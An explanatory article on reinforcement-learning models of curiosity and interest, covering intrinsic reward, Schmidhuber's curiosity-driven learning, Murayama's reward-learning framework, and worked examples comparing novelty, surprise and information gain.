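# Computational models of curiosity and interest as reinforcement learning of knowledge acquisition

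## What does it mean to treat knowledge as a reward?

Reinforcement learning means learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. The term also names the field of computer science that studies this kind of learning, and psychologists and neuroscientists use its equations to describe how people and animals choose. In the early 1990s a few researchers began to extend those equations to curiosity and interest by counting new knowledge as a reward. In most of this research, "curiosity" means a momentary motivation to get a piece of information, and "interest" means a lasting tendency to return to a subject and learn more, though researchers dispute both definitions.

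A woman waiting for a bus wonders which country has the most time zones. She looks it up on her phone and reads that it is France, because of its overseas territories. Nobody pays her for knowing this and she will probably never use it, yet tomorrow she may well look up something equally useless. If reward explains what people learn to do, a theory has to identify the reward here. In models of curiosity, finding out is itself the reward, which is a more direct explanation than supposing that facts earned her praise at school and she still half expects some. Murayama (2022), in *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition*, describes the basic premise of existing models of information seeking as the idea that acquiring knowledge is inherently rewarding and reinforces the search for more.

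### How reinforcement learning works

At any moment a learner is in some state, meaning its situation as far as it can tell. It takes an action, the state changes, and it receives a reward, represented as a single number that is often zero. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Nobody tells the learner the right policy, so it has to try actions and adjust, aiming for as much reward as possible over the long run.

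Most methods do this by estimating value, the reward a learner expects from an action or situation, including later reward. Value can therefore differ from immediate reward. For example, reading the contents page of a good book brings almost no reward, but it has a high value because more reward tends to follow.

Values come from experience. After each action the learner compares the reward it received with the reward it expected, and the difference is the reward prediction error. The value then moves part of the way towards what happened:

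new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

Suppose the woman at the bus stop expects little from looking things up, a value of 0.2, and the answer gives her a reward of 1 (the units are arbitrary). The prediction error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value rises by 0.24, to 0.44. If the next answer is just as good, the error is 0.56 and the value rises to 0.608. A third good answer brings it to about 0.73. Each good answer closes 30% of the remaining gap to 1, so the increases shrink as her expectation approaches the reward. If the value is 0.608 and the next answer is dull, with a reward of 0, the error is −0.608 and the value falls to about 0.43.

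So far the example has only immediate rewards. To handle later ones, the theory multiplies each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 usually written γ, once for every step of delay. The total that the learner tries to maximise is

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after that + …

A learner might choose between a trivia answer worth 0.5 at once and a textbook chapter with two unrewarding pages followed by an insight worth 1. With γ = 0.9 the chapter is worth 0.81, more than the trivia answer, but with γ = 0.5 it is worth only 0.25. A learner with γ = 0 considers only the next reward.

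Discounting also changes the prediction error slightly. The learner now compares its old value with the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the state it has reached. Suppose opening the textbook has a value of 0.2 and brings no reward, but leads to a page with a value of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52, and at the same learning rate the value of opening the book rises to 0.356. Value therefore spreads backwards from the moment of insight to the dull steps before it. This matters for any account of interest because much learning is tedious for long stretches.

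Ordinary reinforcement learners also explore, which is easy to mistake for curiosity, but they do it to get more of the usual kind of reward later. A learner that always takes the action it values most can settle permanently on a mediocre one, because it never finds out that another is better. The common remedy is to have it act at random some of the time. If the woman were comparing bus routes, this kind of exploration would explain why she occasionally tries a new one, but it wouldn't give her a reason to care about time zones.

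### Where the reward comes from

An extrinsic reward comes from outside the learner, such as food, money or points in a game. An intrinsic reward comes from within the learner, here from gaining knowledge or encountering something new. In everyday speech and in much writing on education, "reward" means only the extrinsic kind, such as a gold star or a bonus. In reinforcement learning, the word covers anything that makes a person more likely to repeat the behaviour that came before it.

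Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning have encouraged the narrower reading, because they show reward as an arrow from the environment to the learner. Andrew Barto, one of the field's founders, argues in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that people misread the diagram. The "learner" was meant to represent only the part of an animal that learns from reward, and everything else counts as its environment, including the rest of the brain. A glass of water is an object in the world, but the reward signal arises inside the body, and its size depends on how thirsty the drinker is. On this reading all reward signals are internal, so one could depend on memories and beliefs instead of thirst.

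In the worked example, the answer "France" can reward the woman only once, because afterward she knows it. Including what a person knows in the state accounts for this. Looking things up, or perhaps looking up a certain kind of thing, gained value in the example, and each reward came from a different answer. Animal experiments show a similar dependence on internal state. In one that Barto describes, rats learned to run down an alley for food while hungry. When the experimenter later tested some of them well fed, they immediately ran more slowly, without first having to discover that food had become less rewarding. A value that changes only through the update rule, after each disappointing reward, cannot drop that fast unless hunger is part of the state.

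Barto doubts that there is a clear line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Curiosity usually needs an external object to trigger it, and hunger, a standard example of extrinsic motivation, is internal. He proposes a continuum from rewards with a short and reliable link to survival and reproduction, such as eating, to activities like play and exploration, whose benefits to an animal are real but distant and uncertain. The distinction is still useful for describing experiments, where it is normally clear whether a participant stands to win money.

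The suspicion that curiosity depends on a hidden payoff, such as praise at school, has a long history. In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger and pain, and that anything else becomes rewarding only by regularly coming before the relief of such a need. Barto collects the observations that led most psychologists to reject this explanation of curiosity. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at a mechanical puzzle and learned to unlatch it without errors, though they got no food or water for it.

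Two of Barto's other points make it hard to argue, as a follower of Hull might, that these animals explore because exploring has led them to food before. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn such a connection. A learned reward also loses its power unless the original reward sometimes follows it, while the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without this. These points make a good case for an inborn reward in exploration and manipulation, but a weaker one for trivia. An adult has spent years in schools and jobs that rewarded knowledge, so her appetite for facts could be partly learned even if a rat's appetite for new tunnels is not.

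Explaining behaviour by calling knowledge a reward can also be circular. If a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour, then "she looked it up because knowledge is rewarding" may mean no more than that she looked it up and will do so again. Standard reinforcement learning does not solve this problem because, as Barto notes, it does not specify what produces the reward signal. Saying that she was curious does not help much either. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior*, argue that motivation in this broad sense is something people read into their behaviour or that emerges from mental computations, and that the computations determine the behaviour. A model of curiosity must therefore calculate the size of the reward from something other than the choice it is supposed to explain, such as how rare a situation is or how much an answer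 changes what a person believes. The model then makes predictions that experiments can prove wrong.

### What psychologists had already described

Psychologists had been classifying kinds of curiosity for decades before anyone wrote down such a rule. Daniel Berlyne helped make curiosity a subject for experiments in the 1950s and 1960s. He distinguished perceptual curiosity, aroused by a blurred picture or a strange noise, from epistemic curiosity, which concerns facts and ideas. He also distinguished specific curiosity, the wish for a particular answer, from diversive curiosity, a more general search for something new. The woman's question about time zones is epistemic and specific. If she had been scrolling through her phone with no question in mind, her curiosity would have been diversive.

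Berlyne also proposed that novelty, surprise or incongruity, and complexity make things attractive to explore. He thought people like moderate amounts of these most, because they find the wholly familiar dull and the wholly strange unpleasant. Barto recounts a 1957 experiment by William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise that supports this view. They put rats in a figure-of-eight runway with two striped loops. One loop had horizontal stripes, so the view barely changed as a rat moved, and the other had vertical stripes, which made the view more varied. Rats that first preferred the simpler loop often switched to the more complex one, but rats rarely switched the other way. A second version, with horizontal stripes as the more complex pattern and plain walls as the simpler one, ruled out the possibility that the rats just liked vertical lines. Dember and Earl concluded that experience makes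 a stimulus simpler for the animal, which then comes to prefer something slightly more complex. Many later models try to reproduce this shift in preference.

George Loewenstein's 1994 theory holds that curiosity arises when people notice a gap in their knowledge. Before that, they may have been ignorant for years without minding. Loewenstein likened the gap to a deprivation, which raises the question of whether curiosity is itself unpleasant. Theories still disagree about this. *Curiosity and Metacognition*, a review by Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), reports that people are less motivated to seek information when the gap is very large or very small. It cites a 2009 study by Min Jeong Kang and colleagues, in which people were least curious about a question when they had no clue to the answer or felt too sure of it.

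Berlyne's and Loewenstein's ideas mostly concern seconds or minutes. In 2006, Suzanne Hidi and K. Ann Renninger described how interest develops over years, in four phases. In *triggered situational interest*, something catches a person's attention, such as a film of a volcano shown in class. In *maintained situational interest*, the attention lasts, usually because a teacher, a friend or a project supports it. In *emerging individual interest*, the person starts returning to the subject unprompted and asking their own questions. *Well-developed individual interest* is an enduring attachment that survives difficulty and the loss of outside support. Many people never get past the first phase, and a theory of interest should explain why.

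These ideas fit the vocabulary of reinforcement learning fairly well. A knowledge gap is a feature of the state that makes a reward available. Berlyne's properties could determine the size of the reward. The four phases resemble a value that starts low and depends on outside help, then rises until it can sustain itself. But the psychologists stated their theories in words. They proposed that curiosity peaks at a moderate gap without specifying how large a moderate gap is or what units to measure it in. Computer scientists had to choose numbers for such quantities before their programs could run.

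### Curiosity in computer programs

Douglas Lenat's AM, an early program from 1976 that searched for mathematical concepts, chose its next step using hand-written rules about what was interesting rather than reinforcement learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber later made curiosity a source of reward like any other. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model, the part of a program that predicts how the environment will react.

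Schmidhuber first tried rewarding a program whenever its world model made a wrong prediction. The reward would draw the program to places it did not understand. As the model improved there, the errors and the reward would shrink, and the program would go elsewhere. The scheme fails where events are random, because predictions of them never improve. The errors and the reward continue forever, so the program stays there and learns nothing. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem, after a screen showing static. To solve it, Schmidhuber's 1991 paper replaced the reward for errors with a reward for improvement in the model's predictions.

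The solution took surprisingly little new machinery. At each step the program acted, observed the result and trained its world model on it. A further module estimated how reliable the world model's predictions were, and the change in that estimate became the curiosity reward. The program added this to whatever reward came from outside and gave the sum to Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning the value of each action in each state. Q-learning works the same way whichever part of the sum was larger. (The errors of the world model are a different thing from the reward prediction error in the value update. A world model can be wrong about what will happen next. A reward prediction error concerns only how much reward arrived.)

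To test the idea, Schmidhuber's colleague Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the program in an artificial world of 100 states that reacted to its actions partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The world model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The curious program found the states where there was something to learn and concentrated on them. However, random search is a weak baseline, and a 100-state world is tiny. The experiment showed that the mechanism works, but not whether anything like it operates in people.

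In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner published an experiment that tested the idea on a Sony robot dog in a playroom. According to Desvaux and colleagues, who include Oudeyer, one module learned to predict what the robot would sense after each movement. Another tracked how fast those predictions were improving in different kinds of situation, and the robot's reward was proportional to the improvement. The robot usually chose activities where it expected progress, but sometimes tried others. Over time it moved from simple activities to more complex ones, in an order that nobody had programmed. This progression appealed to psychologists because it resembles how infants develop.

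*Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* (2014), by Frank, Leitner and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, gives a short history that is more reserved. It credits the robot dog as the first physical system driven by learning progress, but notes that the robot picked from ready-made behaviours, that 30% of its actions were random, and that it considered only the reward expected at the next step. In the terms used above, its discount factor was zero. It could not work through a dull stretch to reach a later insight, which a student with a real interest in a subject does all the time.

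Oudeyer and Kaplan also published a survey in 2007 that classified the growing number of proposals. Some reward a learner for what it comes to know, others for what it becomes able to do. Barto leans towards ability. He thinks the need to control the environment drove the evolution of cognition, and that prediction is useful only because it helps with control. He contrasts this with Schmidhuber's view that control comes from behaviour aimed at better prediction, and leaves the dispute to future research. The difference hardly matters for trivia, but it matters a great deal for someone learning the piano, because "knowledge" then has to include skill.

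### Three shared assumptions

Models of this family share three assumptions, one of which is that knowledge can be rewarding in itself. Under this assumption, learning a fact can still bring some reward when the fact can't lead to money, food or praise. Some knowledge may not be rewarding, and people may also seek information for its uses.

Another claim is that people learn what to expect from knowledge. A run of satisfying answers should raise the value of looking for more, and a run of dull ones should lower it, roughly as in the worked example. Someone could accept that knowledge is rewarding and still reject this claim. They might think that each gap in knowledge makes a person curious regardless of how earlier questions turned out. That theory would explain the woman at the bus stop, but it would not easily explain the student whose interest in volcanoes grows over ten years.

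The last assumption is that expected reward guides what people explore. Among the things they could find out, they should tend to choose the one they expect to be most rewarding. They must choose before they know the answer, so they have to estimate its value from what they already know, such as the topic, how unfamiliar it looks, or how well their last few attempts went.

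## How does the reward-learning framework turn curiosity into lasting interest?

The woman at the bus stop learned that France has the most time zones. Treating knowledge as a reward explains why she looked this up and why she might look up something else tomorrow. It explains less well why someone who starts with the same question owns a shelf of books on the history of timekeeping ten years later. The reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition is meant to explain both cases with one process.

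The psychologist Kou Murayama published a first version of the reward-learning framework with two colleagues in 2019 and a fuller one in 2022. According to *From Curiosity to Interest* (2022), a book chapter on the framework, research on curiosity has focused on single searches for information, while research on interest has focused on long-term engagement, and the two fields have had little contact. The framework extends reward-learning models of single searches by adding accumulated knowledge, which persists from one search to the next.

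### One turn of the loop

Suppose the answer about France makes the woman wonder why China, which is about as wide as the mainland United States, keeps a single official time. She has noticed a knowledge gap. She then estimates, usually without being aware of it, how rewarding the answer would be. If the estimate is high enough, she searches, finds that the Communist government put the whole country on Beijing time in 1949, and feels some satisfaction. That satisfaction changes how much reward she expects from the next question of this kind.

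In the reward-learning framework, people estimate how rewarding it would be to close a knowledge gap before they search for the answer, and they leave many gaps open because they expect little reward. This estimate separates the framework from Loewenstein's theory, in which the discomfort of a gap drives the search.

Information seeking includes the mental work of understanding an explanation, as well as looking things up. For example, a student seeks information when working out what a teacher's explanation of how to solve quadratic equations means. The framework can therefore apply to classrooms, where pupils rarely choose the question.

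The reward from an answer depends partly on how much uncertainty it removes and partly on how it fits with what the person already knows, wants and has experienced. The 2019 version groups these together as the knowledge base. For example, many people get a little pleasure from solving a quadratic equation, but a student gets more if she plans to study mathematics or sees a use for it in physics.

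The last step needs a version of the reward prediction error. Marvin and Shohamy (2017), who also treat information as a reward, introduced the term "information prediction error" for the reward value of the information received minus the reward value expected. This error changes expectations, as any reward prediction error does. For example, a reader who correctly guesses the solution of a detective story early on learns little from the ending, so she will expect less from the next one.

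Writers on the framework sometimes treat reward prediction error as the same thing as surprise. A 2025 review, *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, defines the error as the difference between expected and obtained knowledge, and the 2019 version of the framework assumes that unexpected information produces a positive error. But unexpected information can be worthless, as when you guess that a stranger's phone number ends in 4 and it ends in 7. In research by Elisabeth Vogl and colleagues, people looked for more information after learning that something they had confidently believed was false, for example that chameleons match their colour to their surroundings. This finding fits a definition based on either surprise or reward, since the truth about chameleons was probably both surprising and more enjoyable than people expected, but only the definition based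 on reward fits the equation for updating value.

### How the loop closes

The raised expectation can restart the process by making the woman readier to pursue the next gap she notices. What she has learned about China can also restart it, because she can now ask questions she could not have asked before, such as how people in the country's far west manage when the sun rises so late, or why India chose a half-hour offset. Loewenstein had already observed that new information changes a person's idea of "what there is to be known".

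Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation* (2025), divide this second route into three paths. Knowledge raises new questions. It also makes the subject seem more important, so further knowledge is worth more. And it makes the learner more capable, so the next piece is easier to find and understand. Murayama calls the result the self-boosting effect, in which acquired knowledge raises the value of further knowledge on the subject and learning sustains itself. Bardach and Murayama allow that someone may instead learn enough about a subject to decide that it doesn't matter to them.

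An example with invented numbers shows how the routes combine. The woman starts with an expected value of 0.2 for answers about time zones and a learning rate of 0.3. Her first answer brings a reward of 0.5, and each later one brings 0.2 more than the last because she knows more to connect it to. Each answer settles one question and raises two. For comparison, she also starts with an expected value of 0.2 for the sandwiches at an unfamiliar café. She arrives hungry and eats three in a row. The first brings a reward of 0.9, the second 0.5, and the third, when she is nearly full, 0.1.

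| | Reward | Prediction error | New value | Questions open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Second answer | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3 |
| Third answer | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 4 |
| First sandwich | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.41 | – |
| Second sandwich | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.44 | – |
| Third sandwich | 0.1 | −0.34 | 0.34 | – |

The value of answers keeps rising, and the prediction errors grow even though her expectations rise too. The value of sandwiches peaks after the second and then drops. A better model of eating would include hunger in the state, so that the high value of a sandwich eaten when hungry would carry over to the next day. Even in that model, eating lunch would not make her hungrier, whereas getting three answers leaves her with four questions.

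If every answer brought the same reward of 0.5, the value would reach only 0.40 after three answers and would level off at 0.5. Prediction errors alone therefore produce a habit whose value stops rising. New questions give the learner more occasions to search, but they do not raise the value of each search. For the value to keep rising, knowledge has to make later knowledge more rewarding, and this assumption most needs testing.

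The comparison with food also makes the framework look slightly stronger than it is. Murayama contrasts knowledge with extrinsic rewards in general, including money, and being paid does not reduce the desire for money the way eating reduces hunger. Knowledge still differs from money in that a payment does not ordinarily raise new questions.

### What stops it

If the example continued indefinitely, the value of an answer about time zones would end up rising by 0.2 each time, without limit. But most people's curiosity about most subjects stops early, and the framework includes several reasons why.

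People may doubt that they will succeed, or find the effort too great. The framework does not specify how these beliefs combine with expected reward, but a simple way is to multiply the value by the chance of success and compare the result with the effort required. After three answers the woman's value is 0.56. If the effort of reading a book on atomic clocks is 0.25 and she gives herself an 80% chance of following it, the expected reward is about 0.45 and she reads it. If she puts the chance at 40%, the expected reward is 0.22 and she does not. These beliefs also change with experience. A student who fails to understand one chapter expects to fail at the next, avoids it, and so never finds out that it was easier.

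Effort may become less of an obstacle with practice. Bardach and Murayama cite a 2022 experiment by Clay and colleagues in which rewarding people for mental effort made them more willing to take on demanding tasks when they were offered no further reward.

Some knowledge is unpleasant to have. Some pregnant women decline tests for genetic disease because they fear the result, and students may avoid reading about the Holocaust. Marvin and Shohamy found that positive and negative information had unequal effects, which a theory based only on the size of the knowledge gap would not predict. Expected reward therefore has to reflect whether the information is likely to be positive or negative, as well as how much a person would learn from it.

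The loop also stops when people feel that they know enough. Sometimes they are right, as in Bardach and Murayama's example of finding the way to a train station. Knowing the route normally raises no further questions, though it might for someone who has just moved to the city and wants to get to know it. But people often think they understand more than they do. A student who has memorised the quadratic formula may think she understands quadratic equations even though she doesn't know why the formula works. Research on how people judge their own learning has repeatedly found that they overestimate their mastery and stop studying too soon.

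This is a problem for experiments that use trivia questions. Researchers like these questions because each one is self-contained and easy to control, but for the same reason the answers rarely raise further questions. Trivia experiments can therefore test one cycle of the loop but provide little evidence about the next.

### Getting the loop started

People cannot experience the rewards of learning until they begin, and Bardach and Murayama suggest that extrinsic rewards can get them started. For example, a child who writes stories to earn stickers gains some skill and knowledge, begins to enjoy writing, and eventually no longer needs the stickers. They call this change motivation transformation.

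Self-determination theory, an influential account of motivation developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that a person can come to accept an outside goal as her own, but that this motivation never becomes intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own enjoyment. Bardach and Murayama disagree because they think extrinsic and intrinsic rewards drive the same learning process. They point to brain imaging studies in which both kinds of reward activate the same areas, particularly the ventral striatum. This makes a common process plausible, but two rewards can share a brain area without one replacing the other.

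Bardach and Murayama acknowledge that there is little direct evidence. They describe a 2021 study by Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach in which people promised a bonus for a task expected to find it less pleasant, yet enjoyed it more than people without a bonus. A 2010 study by Sheldon and colleagues suggested the opposite. Neither result would show that the enjoyment lasts for years after the payments stop.

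In a 1999 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, Deci and colleagues found that extrinsic rewards often reduced people's intrinsic motivation, which is called the undermining effect. A 2001 meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and colleagues found that rewards tied to the level of performance either increased intrinsic motivation or made no difference. Bardach and Murayama try to reconcile these findings by proposing that rewards help before the reward-learning loop is running. Once it is running, they argue, a conspicuous reward makes people ask whether they are doing the activity for the prize, which distracts them from the satisfaction of learning.

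Most experiments on undermining cover short periods, so they do not test this proposal well. A proper test would offer the same reward to beginners and to people with an established interest, then follow both groups after the reward stopped. The researchers would have to classify people beforehand. Otherwise they could make any result fit the proposal by deciding afterward that the people the reward harmed already had an established interest and the people it helped were beginners.

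### Selectivity, vulnerability and under-appreciation

Murayama argues that knowledge acquisition has three features that learning from extrinsic rewards lacks. In the abstract of a 2021 talk, Murayama listed a fourth, cumulativeness, which seems to have become part of the self-boosting effect.

*Selectivity* means that nobody can be interested in everything. A self-boosting loop would produce this even in someone with no strong initial preferences. Suppose the woman values answers about time zones at 0.21 and answers about bridges at 0.20, and always pursues the higher. After three answers, she values time zones at 0.56 and bridges still at 0.20. A tiny difference, perhaps due to a question that came up by chance, has determined which topic she pursues. If this is right, people's interests should be few, differ widely between people, and depend a good deal on early encounters. A child in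 a family of pianists hears more about piano music than other children, and so has more chances to become interested in it.

*Vulnerability* is how easily the loop breaks, especially near the beginning. After the woman's first answer, the value is 0.29. If a search takes 0.25 in effort, one worthless answer lowers the value to 0.20, which is less than the effort, so she gives up. After three good answers, the same disappointment lowers it from 0.56 to 0.39, and she carries on. This predicts that most new interests will fade and that a dull lesson will do more harm to a beginner than to an enthusiast. But the arithmetic would be the same for a weakly established habit of working for money, so it doesn't explain what makes knowledge different. The difference may be that an employer can announce a wage in advance and restore it after a bad week, while nobody can hand the woman the pleasure of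 understanding.

*Under-appreciation* means that people underrate how rewarding learning will be, so they should predict less enjoyment than they later report and turn down activities they would have liked. Bardach and Murayama suggest that people who begin an activity for an outside reward may overlook the motivation that learning itself will give them. Under the learning rule, repeated good experiences should correct a low expectation, but the correction lags when the rewards keep growing. In the table, every error for an answer is positive because the woman's expectation never catches up with the rising reward. This lag would explain why people underrate a subject they are getting into, but not why they underrate an activity whose rewards stay the same.

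### Two everyday words

No step in the loop is called curiosity or interest, and this is deliberate. Both words are folk concepts, like "enjoyment". People used them to describe their own feelings long before psychologists studied them, and could not observe the mental processes behind those feelings. There is no reason to expect either word to match a single part of the mind, so neither has a correct definition to discover. Researchers can still agree on definitions for convenience. Bardach and Murayama use "curiosity" for the feeling that comes with noticing a knowledge gap, and treat lasting individual interest as the whole process.

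Several researchers object that curiosity and interest are distinct because curiosity ends once a person gets the answer, while interest continues. The framework is compatible with those definitions. Its supporters add that lasting interest grows out of many short episodes of curiosity, so drawing a firm boundary between the two makes it harder to see how one leads to the other.

If "curiosity" and "interest" are folk concepts, it makes sense to ask ordinary people what they mean. In *People's naïve belief about curiosity and interest*, Aslan, Fastrich and colleagues (2021) asked 126 American adults to define each word and then compare the two. Participants described curiosity as an active, fleeting, child-like feeling associated with uncertainty and trying new things, and interest as stable and associated with hobbies and deep knowledge. They considered both innate and pleasant. Nobody thought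 the words meant exactly the same thing, although asking for similarities and differences encourages people to find some.

Members of the same team also trained a simple computer program to tell definitions of curiosity from definitions of interest, after deleting the two words. The program classified 79% of new definitions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. "Hobby" was the strongest sign of interest, while "new", "question" and "world" pointed to curiosity. The program also classified 73% of definitions written by 47 academic experts correctly, so experts use these words much as other people do.

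This agreement only partly supports the framework. It shows that people use the words in the same way, as one would expect of folk concepts, but Aslan and colleagues accept that if people can tell curiosity and interest apart, the words may reflect partly different processes. Henk Schmidt and Jerome Rotgans, however, told 12- and 13-year-olds what they were about to learn, asked how they felt about it, and found that answers about curiosity and situational interest were almost perfectly correlated. The words may therefore describe nearly the same state within a single lesson. The difference is clearest over longer periods, where people speak of having an interest for years.

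### Older distinctions in the new terms

Hidi and Renninger's situational interest corresponds to a loop that cannot yet run by itself. Students may be intrigued that a quadratic equation produces a U-shaped curve, but they expect little from learning more and know too little to ask a good question, so a teacher has to supply the question and the encouragement. In individual interest, the student's own knowledge supplies both, and she tries to graph a cubic equation without being told to. *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest* likewise describes the change as repeated reinforcement that gradually produces a stable interest. This account gives a reason why outside support matters most at the start, but it does not justify dividing the process into exactly four phases, since value and knowledge can both grow by small steps.

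The reward-learning framework easily accommodates Berlyne's specific curiosity, which is a search for the answer to a known question. Diversive curiosity seems harder to explain, because a student browsing a library shelf of detective stories has no particular question. In the framework, she has a general one, roughly what there is to read here, and expects some reward from finding out. Specific and diversive curiosity then differ only in how broad the gap in knowledge is. This account is simple, but it makes the idea of a gap very loose. If wanting "something new about detective stories" counts as noticing a gap, it is hard to think of any exploration that doesn't start with one. The claim that gaps drive exploration can therefore be tested only where researchers can establish what a person has noticed before she starts to look.

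In this framework, perceptual curiosity (aroused by a blurred picture, for example) and epistemic curiosity (aroused by a puzzling fact) are the same process applied to different material. The framework can also explain why curiosity can feel so urgent without assuming that it is unpleasant, because it separates how much people want information from how much they expect to like it.

The framework treats personality traits as expectations of reward that have spread from particular topics to learning in general. Someone who has often enjoyed learning about birds, engines and grammar may come to expect reward from learning about anything, and other people will call her curious. The trait psychologists call need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy hard thinking, becomes a high general value for seeking information, and novelty seeking becomes a high expected reward for anything new. The 2019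 version also lists traits such as sensation seeking and conscientiousness among the influences on whether people start searching, which makes traits both a cause and a product of the loop. They can be both, but then researchers cannot tell from a correlation between being curious and learning a lot which came first.

### How much of this is a formal model?

The framework takes its mathematical rule for updating value from reinforcement learning, and the information prediction error fits that rule exactly. Most of the rest is a diagram explained in words. It does not specify how many questions a new fact raises, how much a year of study adds to the reward of the next answer, or how doubt and effort enter the calculation. Murayama's 2022 paper includes a quantitative illustration, but it shows only what follows from the numbers chosen for it. Murayama and Jach's 2025 critique of motivation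 constructs presents the framework as a rough summary of what existing models have in common.

They also point out that the framework does not specify which kind of information is rewarding. The 2019 version ties the reward to the uncertainty removed and to the fit with existing knowledge. The abstract of a later lecture, *Intrinsic Rewards* (Murayama, 2025), identifies learning progress itself as the reward that keeps people going. These are different quantities. A man who learns who wrote an anonymous letter removes a great deal of uncertainty at once, without getting better at anything. A beginner at chess who loses a little less badly each week makes steady progress but may never feel that a question has been answered. Without a rule for the size of the reward, the framework cannot predict which of them is more likely to seek more knowledge.

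## What exactly is rewarded: novelty, surprise, information gain or learning progress?

Researchers have proposed several rules for setting the size of the reward. The man with the anonymous letter and the chess beginner are both learning, but a rule that gives one of them a large reward may give the other almost none. In *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), a simulation study, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues cite experiments in which rules that reward novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress and empowerment each gave a good description of how people explore. The first four are hard to tell apart in ordinary speech, since new things tend to be surprising and informative too, but their formulas are quite different.

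### Two machines and a count

An arcade has two machines, each with a single button that makes its screen show heads or tails. One works like a fair coin. The other, the regular machine, shows heads every time. Neither pays out, and the player hasn't been told how they work.

She estimates the chances by counting, and she starts as if she had already seen each result once:

estimated chance of heads = (1 + heads seen) ÷ (2 + plays)

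Without the imaginary observations, a single heads would convince her that tails was impossible. Before the first play, she puts the chance of heads at 1/2 on both machines. If she plays each machine 8 times and the coin machine shows four heads and four tails, her estimates become 5/10 for the coin machine and 9/10 for the regular one. After 98 plays of each, with the coin machine's results again evenly split, the estimates are 50/100 and 99/100.

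Learners in models of exploration do the same thing on a larger scale. They count how often each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and use these counts to estimate the chance of each transition, called its transition probability. The simulated learners of Gruaz and colleagues start with one imaginary observation in total, shared equally among the possible outcomes, so they change their estimates a little faster than the player does.

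### Novelty and surprise

Novelty depends only on how often the learner has been somewhere. A common formula is

novelty = −log₂(share of all visits that went to this state)

The logarithm expresses novelty in bits, so each halving of a place's share of visits adds one bit. As before, adding one imaginary visit to each place keeps the novelty of an unvisited place finite.

Suppose there is a third machine at the end of a corridor, which the player has never tried. After 8 plays on each of the first two, the coin machine has 9 of the 19 visits (including the imaginary ones) and a novelty of 1.08 bits. The regular machine has the same novelty, because the formula does not include what the screens showed. The third machine has 1 of the 19 visits and a novelty of 4.25 bits. After 98 plays on each of the first two, the novelty of each falls to 1.01 bits and that of the third machine rises to 7.64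 bits.

Because this formula uses shares of visits, a place becomes novel again while the learner is elsewhere. Gruaz and colleagues show that average novelty is highest when every state gets an equal share of visits, so a novelty seeker who plans far ahead should end up visiting all states about equally often. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) defines novelty more loosely, as a function of how many times a person has met an option, with the shape of the curve estimated from the data. Under that definition, an option that has lost its novelty does not regain it.

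Surprise depends on what the learner expected:

surprise = −log₂(estimated probability of what happened)

A result with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, one with a probability of 1/4 carries 2 bits, and a result that was certain carries none. After 8 plays, the next result from the coin machine carries 1 bit, whether it is heads or tails. Another heads from the regular machine carries −log₂(0.9), or about 0.15 bits, while tails would carry 3.32 bits.

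The review *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, 2023) uses two sequences of letters to distinguish novelty from surprise. One repeats AAAB forever, and the other is random, with A three quarters of the time. B is rarer than A in both, so its novelty, measured by frequency, is 2 bits, against 0.42 for A. In the random sequence, each letter's surprise equals its novelty. But in the repeating sequence, someone who has spotted the pattern knows when B is coming, so neither letter surprises her.

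### Information gain

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the learner's model. Gruaz and colleagues compare the probabilities before and after the update:

information gain = sum over all outcomes of: old probability × log₂(old probability ÷ new probability)

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the old model from the new one. It is zero if nothing changed and positive otherwise. For the coin machine after 8 plays, the old probabilities of heads and tails are both 0.5. If the ninth play shows heads, they become 6/11 (0.545) and 5/11 (0.455). The sum is then 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.545) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.455) = −0.063 + 0.069 = 0.006 bits.

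The following table gives the reward, in bits, from one more play of each machine, assuming that the regular machine shows heads as usual.

| Plays so far | Surprise, coin | Surprise, regular | Information gain, coin | Information gain, regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.0007 |
| 98 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.00007 | 0.0000007 |

The coin machine is as surprising on the ninety-ninth play as on the first. But the information gained from a play has fallen by a factor of more than a thousand, because the player is by then about as sure as she can be that the machine is fair, and one more result hardly changes her estimate. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues prove in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* that the expected information gain from an action falls towards zero as the learner repeats it, whether or not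 its results are random.

The table shows that after the first few plays, the coin machine offers more information gain than the regular machine, because a chance of one half takes longer to estimate than a near certainty. But both gains soon become tiny compared with the 0.085 bits a player can expect from a machine she has never played, so if she seeks information gain, she will not stay at the coin machine when a new one is available.

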